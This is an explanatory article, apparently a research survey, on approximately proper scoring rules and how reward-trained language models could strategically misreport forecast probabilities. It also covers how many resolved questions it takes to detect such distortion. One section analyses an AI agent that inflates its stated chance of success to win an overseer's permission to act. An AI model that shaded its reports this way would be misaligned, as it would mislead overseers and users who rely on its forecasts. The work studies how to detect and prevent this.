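# Approximately proper scoring rules and strategic misreporting by trained models

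## What does a proper scoring rule guarantee, and on what conditions?

A scoring rule assigns a number to a probability forecast based on the eventual outcome. Weather services, economists and forecasting tournaments use scoring rules to compare forecasters, and AI researchers now use them as rewards when training language models to forecast. A scoring rule is proper if reporting the probability it believes gives a forecaster at least as high an expected score as any other report. This guarantee holds exactly only in an idealised case. In practice, a model trains on a finite set of questions, some outcomes are recorded incorrectly, programmers clip extreme scores, and the optimiser stops early or rescales the reward. The theory of approximately proper scoring concerns how much misreporting these departures allow.

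Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that weather forecasters were "hedging" or "playing the system" because it was often easier to work out how a forecast would affect the score than to predict the weather. Brier proposed having forecasters state probabilities and penalising the squared error. In the paper's example, it rained on three of ten occasions. Forecasting 30% every time would have given a penalty of 0.42, and forecasting 20% every time would have given 0.44. The real forecasts, which varied from day to day, had a penalty of 0.19. I. J. Good proposed a logarithmic score in 1952, and according to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, John McCarthy first stated the general condition clearly in 1956.

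### Definitions and two standard rules

Take a yes/no question. The outcome Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The forecaster's own probability is p, the report is r, and the score is S(r, Y), with higher numbers better. The expected score, by the forecaster's own lights, is

p · S(r, 1) + (1 − p) · S(r, 0).

A rule is proper if r = p maximises this expression for every p, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. This is the standard definition, which *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) sets out for outcomes of any kind. Strictness matters because a rule that gives every report a score of zero is proper but useless.

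Some natural scoring rules are not proper. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, considers a forecaster whose score is the probability she gave to what happened. Suppose she believes 70% sun, 20% cloud and 10% rain. Her expected score is 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54 if she reports those beliefs, but 0.70 if she claims to be certain of sun.

The Brier score for a yes/no question is (Y − r)², and lower is better, so its negative serves as a reward. (Brier's original version also counted the error on "no", which doubles every figure.) To prove that it is strictly proper, write Y − r as (Y − p) + (p − r) and square. The cross term averages to zero, because p is the average of Y, which leaves

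expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The forecaster cannot control p(1 − p), the uncertainty of the event itself. The other term is zero when r = p and positive otherwise. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) uses this score as the baseline for an unskilled predictor.

The log score is ln r if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it does not. Setting the derivative of its expectation to zero gives p/r = (1 − p)/(1 − r), whose only solution is r = p. The penalty for a confident mistake is at most 1 under the Brier score but has no limit under the log score, where it is 4.6 for giving 1% to something that then happens and 9.2 for giving it 0.01%. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to numerical quantities such as tomorrow's temperature.

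### Regret

Regret is the expected score that a forecaster loses by reporting r instead of p. For the Brier score, it is (r − p)², as the proof above shows, or, with several possible outcomes, the squared distance between the two lists of probabilities. For the log score, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. A forecaster who believes 70% and reports 60% loses 0.01 under the Brier score and about 0.022 under the log score.

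These are instances of one geometric fact, which Neyman explains with a picture. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecaster with belief p. For the negative Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p), a shallow bowl that starts at 0, sinks to −0.25 in the middle and returns to 0. Reporting r fixes two payments, one for each outcome, and their average is a straight line when plotted against the belief. That line touches the bowl at r and lies below it everywhere else. Regret is the vertical gap at p between the curve and this tangent:

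regret = G(p) − G(r) − G′(r)(p − r).

Mathematicians call such a gap a Bregman divergence. With p = 0.7 and r = 0.6, the curve is at −0.21 and the tangent is at −0.22, so the gap is 0.01, as before. Gneiting and Raftery prove that, apart from some technical exclusions, a rule is strictly proper exactly when it comes from a strictly convex G in this way.

The picture also shows that the guarantee is weak for small misreports, because a smooth curve and its tangent hardly separate near the point of contact. Under any strictly proper rule, an honest report has the best expected score, but a nearly honest one scores almost as well. Misreporting by ten percentage points worsens the expected Brier score by 0.01, while misreporting by one point worsens it by only 0.0001.

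### Training a model on a score

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to the reward its own outputs earn, whereas supervised training adjusts it towards correct outputs it is shown. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions drawn from news events that had already resolved. For each question, the model saw only information from before a cutoff date and wrote eight lines of reasoning, each ending in a probability. The training program scored the eight forecasts against the outcome, then made the text behind the above-average ones more likely and the rest less likely. The method is a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which is common in this field.

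Suppose a model answers one question three times, giving 50%, 60% and 80%, and the event happens. The negative Brier scores are −0.25, −0.16 and −0.04, which average −0.15. The update makes the 80% answer more likely and the other two, which scored below average, less likely. An answer of 100% would have scored even better on that question. The procedure never uses what the model believes, and honest probabilities can come only from the balance over many questions. If seven in ten questions with similar evidence resolve yes, the upward and downward pushes cancel at 70%.

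A reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise has no such balance point, and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that it leads to overconfidence. The same paper describes a small fix, in which the model samples an answer from its own probabilities and the probability it gave that answer is subtracted from the reward. The average update is then exactly half the update that would reduce the Brier score directly.

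### What a model's "own probability" can mean

The definitions assume the forecaster has a belief p. A person has, at least roughly, a belief to compare with the report, but for a language model several quantities could count as p.

A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, such as "Yes". *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues against reading these numbers as probabilities of events. "Heads" and "The coin landed on Heads" describe the same outcome, but the model divides probability between them, and without further instructions the split reflects how often people use each phrase.

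Another candidate benchmark is the best forecast that the evidence supports. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search dated news articles before forecasting. They split its regret into an information gap (it missed relevant articles) and a reporting gap (its forecast differs from the best one given the articles it found). This benchmark works well for measuring accuracy but is less useful for measuring honesty, because a model that reasons badly from good evidence shows a reporting gap even when it sincerely reports its conclusion.

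Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, infer a model's beliefs from its behaviour. They gave a model 16 prompts about the same case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet at stated odds. They repeated this for 500 cases in each of three fields: screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Then they tested whether a single hidden number per case could account for all the answers, and for the most capable models it largely could. A number inferred from one group of answers put the held-out answers in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time. In the best models, one plainly stated probability had more than 90% of that predictive power.

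This is decent evidence that strong models have hidden beliefs that their reports could be faithful to, but it does not show that the reports are faithful. Smolin and Wilder use the stated probability to set the numerical scale of the hidden belief, so if a model shaded all its stated probabilities by the same rule, the inferred belief would shift with them. The shading would show up only as a mismatch between the odds at which the model acts and the odds in its instructions. In the strongest model they plotted, that mismatch was small. They also found, in the two models they checked, that about half the variation in stated probabilities on a given case came from which line of reasoning the model happened to write. So p should be taken as the number that best explains what a particular run of a model would choose after its reasoning.

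### The conditions

Properness turns into honest forecasts only if several other things hold.

- The reward is the exact proper score. Multiplying it by a positive constant is harmless, and so is adding a term that ignores the report. Most other changes are not. Meteorologists often quote skill scores, which express a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery point out that these are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For the Brier skill score, Allan Murphy had shown in 1973 that the benefit of hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows, an early case of a rule that is only approximately proper.
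- The recorded outcome is the true one. Otherwise the best report is the probability of the record, errors included.
- The forecaster cares about the expected score and nothing else. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, stresses how much this assumes. If a point of score is worth twice as much to a forecaster when the event happens, a belief of 50% makes 67% the best report. A forecaster who dislikes risk will shade Brier forecasts towards 50%, where the two possible payments are equal.
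- The forecast does not influence the outcome, and the outcome does not leak into the evidence. Ye and colleagues need both assumptions for their proof that training on a proper score closes the two gaps.
- The optimisation runs to the end. Turtel and colleagues trained the same model under five strictly proper rules, all with the same ideal solution, and got five different forecasters. Average calibration error, the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, ranged from 0.043 under the log score to 0.095 under a rule that concentrates on forecasts near 50%. The main comparison had one training run per rule, so some of that spread may be chance. But there is a theoretical reason to expect differences: as Waghmare and Ziegel note, proper rules agree about the perfect forecast and can rank imperfect ones differently, even with unlimited data.

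### Shifted optimum and slack

When a condition fails, one of two things can go wrong, and they call for different remedies.

The reward may have its maximum at a false report: a shifted optimum. Ye and colleagues give an example from ordinary programming practice. The log score is infinitely bad when something happens that the forecaster called impossible, so programmers often put a floor under it and treat any probability below 0.001, for the outcome that occurred, as 0.001. Now take an event with a true chance of 0.0005. If it happens, the floor makes an honest report and a report of zero equally bad. If it does not happen, zero scores slightly better. Zero is therefore the better report, and the same arithmetic favours zero over honesty for any chance up to about 0.27%. More data and better optimisation only push the model harder towards the false answer. The cure is to change the reward.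 Turtel and colleagues clip the forecast itself to between 0.001 and 0.999 before scoring it, and under that version zero merely ties with the honest report. (The main AlphaBet runs use the Brier score, which needs no floor.)

In the other case, called slack, an honest report still has the best expected score, but a false one worsens it too little for anyone to notice. A model that believes 70% and reports 72% loses 0.0004 in expected Brier score. Whether the event happens changes the score on that question by about 0.4, a thousand times as much. The Brier-trained and log-trained models of Turtel and colleagues scored 0.1648 and 0.1653 on 965 test questions, so a two-point distortion on every question would worsen the expected score by less than the difference between those two models. More data does help in this case, because it makes smaller losses detectable.

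A scoring rule's optimum can shift away from the honest report even when the gain from misreporting is small. In the floored log score, reporting zero instead of 0.0005 gains only about 0.0005, which training may never pick up. The shifted optimum shows the direction of the pressure on a model, but judging whether the model will move also requires knowing the size of the gain.

### Misreports and errors

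Distortion is any difference between the reported probability and the forecaster's own probability. A sincere report of a mistaken belief is not distorted, no matter how badly it scores. Distortion can be an error, such as a habit of rounding to the nearest 10%, or a strategic misreport, made because it benefits the forecaster.

Distinguishing a misreported belief from an honest but wrong one takes evidence beyond the score, because, as Neyman observes, the same Bregman divergence measures the expert's loss in both cases. In Tsakas's example, Democrats and Republicans in the United States state very different chances for their candidates even when accuracy pays. They may truly disagree, or they may be overstating their own candidate's chances to show support. The proposed test begins with a scoring rule that pays in chances of winning a fixed prize, then offers a choice between two coin tosses.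 The first gives either both the prize and a donation to the Democratic campaign, or neither. The second gives exactly one of the two. Anyone who values the prize more if the Democrat wins will want the prize and the donation to come together, and the same preference gives them a reason to overstate the Democrat's chances. Choosing the first toss therefore exposes an inflated report, though it does not reveal the true belief.

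## How far can a forecast be distorted for a given loss of score?

"Approximately" can describe either the score or the report. A scoring rule is approximately proper if no misreport gains more than a small amount, ε, of expected score over honesty. That is, for every belief p and every report r,

expected score of reporting p ≥ expected score of reporting r − ε.

*Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (2025) states this definition so that it covers reports on several quantities at once. A rule is approximately truthful if all of the forecaster's best reports lie within a small distance, γ, of its beliefs. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) applies the same definition to contests, where the best reports are those that no other report beats, whatever the rivals do.

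*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) describes limiting the distance between report and belief as a stronger requirement than limiting the gain from misreporting. For example, suppose a rule's score is 0.0001 times the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. All scores fall between 0 and 0.0001, so misreporting can gain at most 0.0001, and the rule is approximately proper with ε = 0.0001. Yet a forecaster who believes an event has a 51% chance does best by reporting 100%. Multiplying any bounded rule's scores by a small enough positive constant makes the rule approximately proper in this sense, but doesn't change which report is best.

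A small ε limits how far the report can be from the forecaster's belief when the reward contains an exact proper score that penalises misreports. Suppose the reward is the negative Brier score plus a disturbance that never favours one report over another by more than ε on average. The best report then has a Brier regret of at most ε, because otherwise reporting the true belief would give a higher expected reward. The distortion is therefore at most the largest distance between report and belief that keeps the regret within ε.

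### The square-root conversion

Regret has a practical meaning that makes this distance easy to work out. Suppose someone can pay c for protection against an event that would otherwise cost them 1. They should pay if the event's probability is above c. Acting on the report r instead of the belief p changes their choice only if c lies between the two, and the mistake then costs them |p − c| on average. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) relies on a theorem that Schervish published in 1989: every sufficiently regular proper score for a yes/no question adds up losses of this kind over all thresholds c, giving each threshold some weight. So

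regret = ∫ |p − c| · weight(c) dc, over the thresholds between p and r.

The weight at c is the curvature (second derivative) of G, the bowl-shaped curve of an honest forecaster's expected score. The Brier score weights every threshold by 2, so the integral is (r − p)². The log score weights threshold c by 1/(c(1 − c)), which is 4 at 50% and about 101 at 1%.

Suppose the weight is at least λ everywhere. The integral of |p − c| alone is (r − p)²/2, so

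regret ≥ (λ/2)(r − p)².

*Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (2012) introduced the name "λ-strongly proper" for rules that satisfy this inequality. Rearranging it gives the conversion from score to distance. A report with regret ε satisfies

|r − p| ≤ √(2ε/λ).

λ is 2 for the Brier score, and *Surrogate regret bounds for generalized classification performance metrics* (2015) notes that it is 4 for the log score. A regret of 0.0001 therefore limits the distortion to 1 percentage point under the Brier score and about 0.7 points under the log score.

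Because of the square root, a hundredfold cut in regret reduces the possible distortion only tenfold. A small shift can also hurt the user of a forecast much more than the forecaster. Under Brier, the forecaster loses d² by shifting a report by d, but a user can lose almost d if their decision threshold lies between the forecaster's belief and the report, close to the report. For a shift of one percentage point, the forecaster loses 0.0001 and the user can lose almost 0.01.

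Bao and Takatsu (2024), in *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order*, prove that for a broad class of strictly proper rules, the guaranteed bound on the distance between the reported and honest forecasts cannot shrink faster than the square root of the regret. Switching to another rule in this class therefore does not improve on the square-root rate.

### Why the conversion needs curvature

If G has a straight stretch, the tangent coincides with the curve there, so the forecaster can move its report along the stretch without losing expected score. Strict properness rules out straight stretches. Bao and Takatsu show that strict properness is necessary and sufficient for the report to converge to the belief as regret goes to zero.

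Under a strictly proper rule, the guarantee can still be weaker than a square root near some forecasts, because a strictly convex curve can have zero curvature at a single point. Bao and Takatsu give the example of the pseudo-spherical rules, which have an adjustable exponent. When the exponent is above 2, these rules are still strictly proper, but no positive λ works for them. With an exponent of 3, the curvature close to zero is roughly c. A forecaster who is sure that an event will not happen, but reports a small probability r, then loses only about r³/3. A regret of 0.0001 allows a report of about 6%, and reducing the distortion tenfold requires cutting the regret a thousandfold.

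### What a shift costs under Brier and under log

The Brier cost of a shift, d², is the same at every belief. Under the log score, a shift small enough for the weight to stay roughly constant costs about

d² / (2p(1 − p)).

This is 2d² at a belief of 50% and about 50d² at 1%. The table gives exact values.

| Belief | Report | Regret under Brier | Regret under log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
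| 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 10% | 11% | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
| 1% | 1.9% | 0.00008 | 0.0026 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |
| 1% | 0% | 0.0001 | unlimited |

Under the Brier score, reporting a 1% risk as 0.1% has a smaller regret than reporting a 50% risk as 51%. Under the log score, the first misreport has about 70 times the regret of the second. Comparing rows matters more than comparing columns, because doubling a score doubles all its regrets and changes nothing else.

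The log score penalizes understating a rare event's probability more than overstating it by the same amount. Shifting a forecast from 1% down to 0.1% loses more than five times as much score as shifting it up to 1.9%, because the score's weight rises to about 1,000 at 0.1% and falls to about 54 at 1.9%. The approximation gives a loss of 0.004 for both shifts.

Which pattern is better depends on the decisions the forecast informs. When protection costs half a percent of the possible loss, it is worth buying at a risk of 1% but not at 0.1%, and the Brier score barely penalizes reporting one instead of the other. The log score's extra weight at the extremes doesn't help if every decision threshold lies between 30% and 70%.

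### Spreading or concentrating the distortion

An average score limits only the average regret. Under Brier, if a share f of forecasts each move by d and the rest are honest, the mean regret is f · d². With a mean regret of 0.0001, a forecaster could move

- every forecast by 1 percentage point,
- one forecast in 100 by 10 points, or
- one forecast in 10,000 by 100 points, which means reporting 0% for something it is sure will happen.

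Monroe and colleagues define approximate truthfulness in two ways, and only the second distinguishes these cases. The first uses the root-mean-square distance between reports and beliefs, which is 0.01 in all three. The second uses the largest distance on any single event, which is 0.01, 0.1 and 1 respectively. Under the Brier score, mean regret is the square of the root-mean-square distance, so it determines that distance exactly, but it barely limits how far the worst forecast in a large set can be from the belief.

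For the same loss of score, concentrating the distortion in fewer forecasts makes each error larger but reduces the total shift. The average shift per forecast is 1 point when the distortion is spread evenly, 0.1 points when it falls on one forecast in 100, and 0.01 points when it falls on one in 10,000. An even shift in one direction does the most harm to someone who adds up or averages many forecasts, because the errors do not cancel out, while a concentrated shift does the most harm to someone who relies on a single forecast.

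The log score leaves less room than the Brier score for concentrating distortion in a few forecasts, especially when probabilities are near 0 or 1. With the same average loss of 0.0001, one forecast in 100 could move from 50% to 57%, or from 1% to about 3%, compared with 1% to 11% under Brier. One in 10,000 could drop from 90% to about 24% under the log score, but none could drop to zero. These are the shifts that the average loss permits. Whether a trained model would concentrate its distortion this way, and how many resolved questions it would take to detect it, remain open questions.

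### A small outside interest

So far the misreport has only had a cost. Now suppose that higher forecasts also bring the forecaster some benefit, worth w per unit of probability. A model might earn this if the people rating its answers slightly prefer optimistic ones. Its expected reward, leaving out the part it cannot control, is

−(r − p)² + w · r.

The slope of this expression is −2(r − p) + w, which is zero at

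r = p + w/2.

The forecaster gives up w²/4 in Brier score and collects w²/2 from the outside interest, for a net gain of w²/4. If w is 0.02, it reports one percentage point too high, loses 0.0001 in score and comes out 0.0001 ahead. The combined reward is thus approximately proper with ε = 0.0001 and approximately truthful with γ = 0.01. (If p + w/2 is above 1, the forecaster simply reports 100%.)

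However small w is, it shifts the optimal report away from the honest forecast. The score lost to a small misreport is proportional to the square of its size, while the gain from the outside interest is proportional to the size itself, so the gain exceeds the loss when the misreport is small enough.

Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, prove a general version for smooth strictly proper rules. For a weak outside interest, the shift in the forecast is approximately the slope of that interest divided by the curvature of the score, and the lost score is approximately the squared slope divided by twice the curvature. Under the log score, the shift is about w · p(1 − p), where w is the slope. With w = 0.02, the forecast shifts by about 0.5 percentage points at a belief of 50% and 0.02 percentage points at a belief of 1%.

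When the outside interest is known, a reader can correct the forecasts or the designer can change the reward. Under the Brier score, the shift is the same for every belief away from 0 and 1, so the reader can subtract w/2 from each forecast. Alternatively, the designer can cancel the interest by deducting w · r from the reward. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) derives such "compensation rules" for experts who care about the decision their forecast will influence. An exact correction requires full knowledge of what the expert wants. With partial knowledge, Boutilier can only bound the damage, and the bounds depend partly on how curved the score is.

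A benefit granted once a report reaches a threshold can distort the report much more than one that grows steadily with it. Lovén and Tarkoma analyse an AI agent that reports its chance of success and receives permission to act if the report is high enough. In their running example, permission adds the equivalent of 0.09 to the agent's Brier score. The agent will therefore accept a loss of up to 0.09 in accuracy score to get permission, which lets it inflate its report by up to √0.09, or 30 percentage points. If the benefit instead rose steadily from 0 at a report of 0% to 0.09 at a report of 100%, the agent would inflate its report by only 4.5 points.

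Suppose the overseer in this example wants to approve only actions with at least a 40% chance of success. If it sets the bar at 40%, agents with a chance between 10% and 40% will claim 40%. If it sets the bar at 70%, agents below 40% would lose more score by claiming 70% than approval is worth to them, while agents above 40% will report at least 70%. The overseer then approves exactly the right actions, even though every agent between 40% and 70% reports 70%. Lovén and Tarkoma point out that this inflation is harmless if the overseer uses the report only to approve or refuse, but harmful if someone else reads it as a probability, such as a clinician looking at a triage score. The overseer must also know how much the agent values approval relative to accuracy, which in practice it would have to estimate.

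The scorer sees only the outcome, not p, and no scoring rule based on outcomes can produce a penalty proportional to |r − p| at every belief. With such a penalty, each step away from honesty would lose a fixed amount of score, and any weaker outside incentive would leave the forecast unchanged. A scoring rule can produce a similar penalty at chosen points if G has a corner there.

### Rules designed for stronger incentives

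Corners are useful because a bounded score has limited curvature. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the slope of G can rise by at most 2 in total as the forecast goes from 0 to 1, which follows from adding two constraints in *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2022). The Brier score reaches this limit with its curvature spread evenly. No other rule with the same range can have a λ above 2, and a rule that penalizes misreports more heavily than the Brier score in one region must penalize them less in another. The limit doesn't apply to the log score because its penalties are unbounded.

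Li and colleagues wanted a rule that gives forecasters the strongest reason to do research before answering, measured by how much an honest forecaster's expected score rises when it learns something. When the forecast is a single number, the best bounded rule has a V-shaped G, with two straight lines meeting at the prior, which is the probability before any research. For a prior of 50%, *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) gives a simple version of the rule, which awards 1 point if the report is on the correct side of 50% and 0 otherwise.

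Suppose research would move a forecaster from 50% to either 40% or 60%, with equal chances. The research would raise the forecaster's expected score from 0.5 to 0.6 under the V-shaped rule, but by only 0.01 under the Brier score. If doing the research is equivalent to losing 0.05 points, it is worthwhile only under the V-shaped rule. Li and colleagues prove that when the best rule offers a gain of g, the Brier score offers at least g², so this gap is the worst case.

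The V-shaped rule achieves this by making the score depend only on which side of 50% the report falls. A forecaster who believes the probability is 60% can report 51% or 100% and expect the same score, so the regret is zero and the square-root conversion puts no limit on the distortion. The rule is proper but not strictly proper. Even a tiny outside incentive to report higher numbers is therefore enough to move every report above 50% to 100%.

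The V-shaped rule does penalize reports that cross 50%. A forecaster who believes 40% loses 0.2 by reporting a probability above 50%, whereas under Brier it would lose only 0.01 by reporting 50%. A fixed reward for crossing 50% would therefore have to be about twenty times as large to make misreporting worthwhile under the V-shaped rule. This protection matters more than a precise forecast to a user who only needs to know whether the probability is above a known threshold.

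Li and colleagues observe that mixing in a tiny amount of a strictly proper rule makes the V-shaped rule strictly proper too, and for their purpose they see no meaningful difference between the two. This agrees with the formal test in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), where a rule is strictly proper if it puts positive weight on almost every threshold. But the amount mixed in affects how far a forecast can be distorted. A blend of 99% V-shaped rule and 1% Brier has a weight of only 0.02 away from the corner. A regret of 0.0001 therefore allows a distortion of 10 points, compared with 1 point under the Brier rule. An outside interest of w = 0.02, which moves a Brier forecast by one point, moves a 60% forecast to 100% under the blend.

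The designer also has to know the prior, because the corner belongs there. When the prior is unknown, the Brier score does reasonably well. Li and colleagues prove that its worst-case incentive for research is at least 1/32 of what any single bounded rule could guarantee. This bound is loose, but it shows that the Brier score's weakness here comes mostly from having to work for every prior at once.

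The V-shaped rule discards detail but is robust to risk aversion, which pulls Brier forecasts towards 50%. It has only two possible payments, so anyone who prefers the larger one will choose the likelier side, however risk-averse they are. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) proves that the two-payment rule split at 50% is essentially the only rule that stays proper for every degree of risk aversion, apart from rules whose payments ignore the report.

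With several questions, the same approach discards even more. Li and colleagues had peer grading in mind, where students assess one another's work on many points and teaching staff check the marks. If careful reading settles only one point in many, averaging a separate score for each point can give students very little reason to read carefully. Their alternative applies the V-shaped rule only to the point on which the student is most confident. This keeps the incentive strong however many points there are, but a student can distort all the other marks without losing any score, provided they still look less certain than the one that is scored.

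## How many resolved questions does it take to detect a distortion?

A tester who sees only scores and outcomes can detect a distortion once it worsens the scores by more than chance variation in the outcomes would plausibly explain. In a favourable case, this takes about 1,600 resolved questions if every forecast is off by five percentage points, and about 40,000 if every forecast is off by one point.

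Suppose a forecaster believes p, which is also the event's true probability, and reports p + d. On a single question, the distortion changes the Brier score by

(p + d − Y)² − (p − Y)² = d² + 2d(p − Y).

The mean change is the regret, d². The variance of Y is p(1 − p), so the variance of the change is 4d²p(1 − p). In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) derive the same formula for the gap between an AI agent's Brier score and that of the market price on the same question.

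At p = 0.5, the standard deviation of the change is exactly d. A five-point shift therefore costs 0.0025 on average, while luck moves the cost by 0.05 on each question, twenty times as much. Averaging over n independent questions divides the luck by √n. The average cost reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for a statistically significant result, when

n = 16p(1 − p) / d².

This gives the 1,600 and 40,000 above. The threshold is lenient, because a distortion of that size would cross it only about half the time. By the standard calculation, a distortion must be about 2.8 standard errors to be caught 80% of the time, which roughly doubles the number of questions needed, to 3,100 and 78,000. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) applies the same calculation to model leaderboards.

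Someone who knew the honest probabilities could detect a distortion without any outcomes, by subtracting those probabilities from the reports. The calculation is useful because it gives a best case for methods that, like training, work only from scores.

A more direct test compares the average forecast with the share of events that happened. If every forecast is d too high, the expected gap is d, which equals two standard errors after 4p(1 − p)/d² questions. This is a quarter of what the score comparison needs, or 400 questions for a five-point shift and 10,000 for a one-point shift. The score comparison is weaker because it effectively tests whether the observed frequency is closer to the honest forecast or to the report. The midpoint between those two is only d/2 from the true frequency, while the direct test uses the full distance d.

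The tester can run the direct test without knowing p for each question, but the forecaster's beliefs must be right on average, because a sincere overestimate produces the same gap as a misreport. The tester also needs to know which way the shift goes, because upward and downward distortions cancel out.

Small shifts are easier to detect among rare events, where outcomes vary less. If a forecaster reports 0.1% for 500 independent risks that are really 1%, about five of them will happen, while the reports imply an average of 0.5. Detecting the same shift of 0.9 percentage points near 50% would take more than 12,000 questions, even with the direct test.

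### Without an honest reference

Suppose a tester has one set of questions with honest forecasts and a separate set with suspect ones, and can compare only their average scores. The noise in this comparison doesn't shrink with the distortion, because each score carries the full variation of its own question. If individual Brier scores have variance V, detecting a distortion of size d at two standard errors takes about 8V/d⁴ questions in each set, so halving the distortion multiplies the number needed by sixteen. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, which is plausible for forecasts of real events, the tester needs about 51,000 questions per set to detect a five-point shift and 32 million to detect a one-point shift.

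Putting the same questions to two different models helps less than the 1,600 figure suggests. That figure applies only when the two sets of forecasts differ by the distortion alone, and different models also disagree for ordinary reasons. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that if an agent typically differs from the market by 15 points, detecting a Brier advantage of 0.02 takes about 350 questions. A uniform five-point distortion worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0025, for which their formula gives about 22,000 questions. For a one-point distortion, it gives 14 million. The number needed again grows as 1/d⁴, because the ordinary disagreement between the models does not shrink with the distortion.

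The best reference is a forecaster with the same information and reasoning as the suspect model, such as an earlier version of that model. But if the earlier version has the same distortion, comparing the two won't reveal it.

### Distorting only some forecasts

If a fraction f of the forecasts is shifted by d and the rest are honest, the average scoring penalty is f · d², and the paired comparison needs 16p(1 − p)/(f · d²) questions. With 1% of forecasts shifted by five points, that is 160,000 questions, compared with 1,600 when every forecast is shifted. The tester still needs 1,600 distorted forecasts, but must also collect 99 honest ones for each.

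For beliefs near 50%, the number of resolved questions a paired score comparison needs to detect a distortion is about 4 divided by the mean regret. A mean regret of 0.0001 therefore takes about 40,000 questions to detect, whether the forecaster concentrates the distortion on a few questions or spreads it across many.

A distortion is harder to detect when it affects only some forecasts. If a model shifts a fraction f of its forecasts by d each, its average forecast moves by only f · d, so the number of questions needed to detect the shift by comparing the average forecast with the observed frequency grows as 1/f². If one forecast in 100 moves up by ten points, this test needs a million questions. A tester who suspects a particular subject can test that subject alone, and 100 resolved questions near 50% are then enough to reveal a ten-point shift. Searching through many subjects requires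 a stricter threshold for each one, since some will look distorted by chance.

### Correlated questions

These figures assume that the questions are independent. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model in September 2024 forecasting American politics and economics for 2025. The presidential election affects many of the answers, so the total score depends on a few correct guesses. An honest forecaster who thought the election was close could look badly biased on dozens of questions at once.

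A standard correction divides the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions in each related group and ρ is the correlation within a group. As *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates, groups of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1 reduce the effective sample to 29% of the nominal one. Adding questions to the same groups soon stops helping, because at that correlation a group of any size is worth at most ten independent questions. Matching 40,000 independent questions would therefore take at least 4,000 groups.

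Estimating the correction is hard too. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that the usual methods for grouped data understate the error when there are few groups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical language-model evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If the true error is twice the reported one, the tester needs four times as many questions to reach the reported precision.

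### What existing question sets can detect

The evaluation set of Turtel and colleagues has 965 questions, of which 28.5% resolved yes. The outcome variance p(1 − p) is about 0.20 for someone who always forecasts that rate. For a calibrated forecaster, its average equals the Brier score, which was about 0.165 for the better models. A paired score comparison could therefore detect a uniform shift no smaller than 5 to 6 percentage points, and the direct test could detect one about half that size. If the questions came in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, the 6-point threshold would rise to nearly 11.

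Larger sets exist. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that wrote 1,499 questions and resolved all but five. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) draws 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The table assumes independent questions, an outcome variance of 0.20 and a threshold of two standard errors.

| Question set | Questions | Smallest shift, paired scores | Smallest shift, direct test |
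|---|---|---|---|
| Planned trial, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov | 350 | 9.6 points | 4.8 points |
| Turtel and colleagues | 965 | 5.8 points | 2.9 points |
| *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* | 1,494 | 4.6 points | 2.3 points |
| *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* | 3,000 | 3.3 points | 1.6 points |

The paired column is optimistic because it assumes an otherwise identical honest forecaster. When Turtel and colleagues compared their trained models with the untrained one, the 95% intervals extended about 0.01 in Brier score on either side of each difference. A uniform distortion of about ten points would raise the expected score by that much. When they repeated the Brier training with three random seeds, the scores ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a spread about as large as the increase from a seven-point distortion. They sampled five forecasts per question,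 which reduces the randomness of the forecasts but adds no new outcomes.

Polymarket has more than 600,000 resolved markets, enough in principle to reveal a shift of about a quarter of a percentage point. But many of those markets are related, and a fair test can use only questions whose answers the model hasn't already seen. Mistakes in the recorded outcomes also start to matter at this scale. Paleka and colleagues mention an error rate of 1 to 5% in one automatically resolved set, and if those errors are mostly in one direction, collecting more questions won't remove the bias they cause.

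### Overfitting to a small set of outcomes

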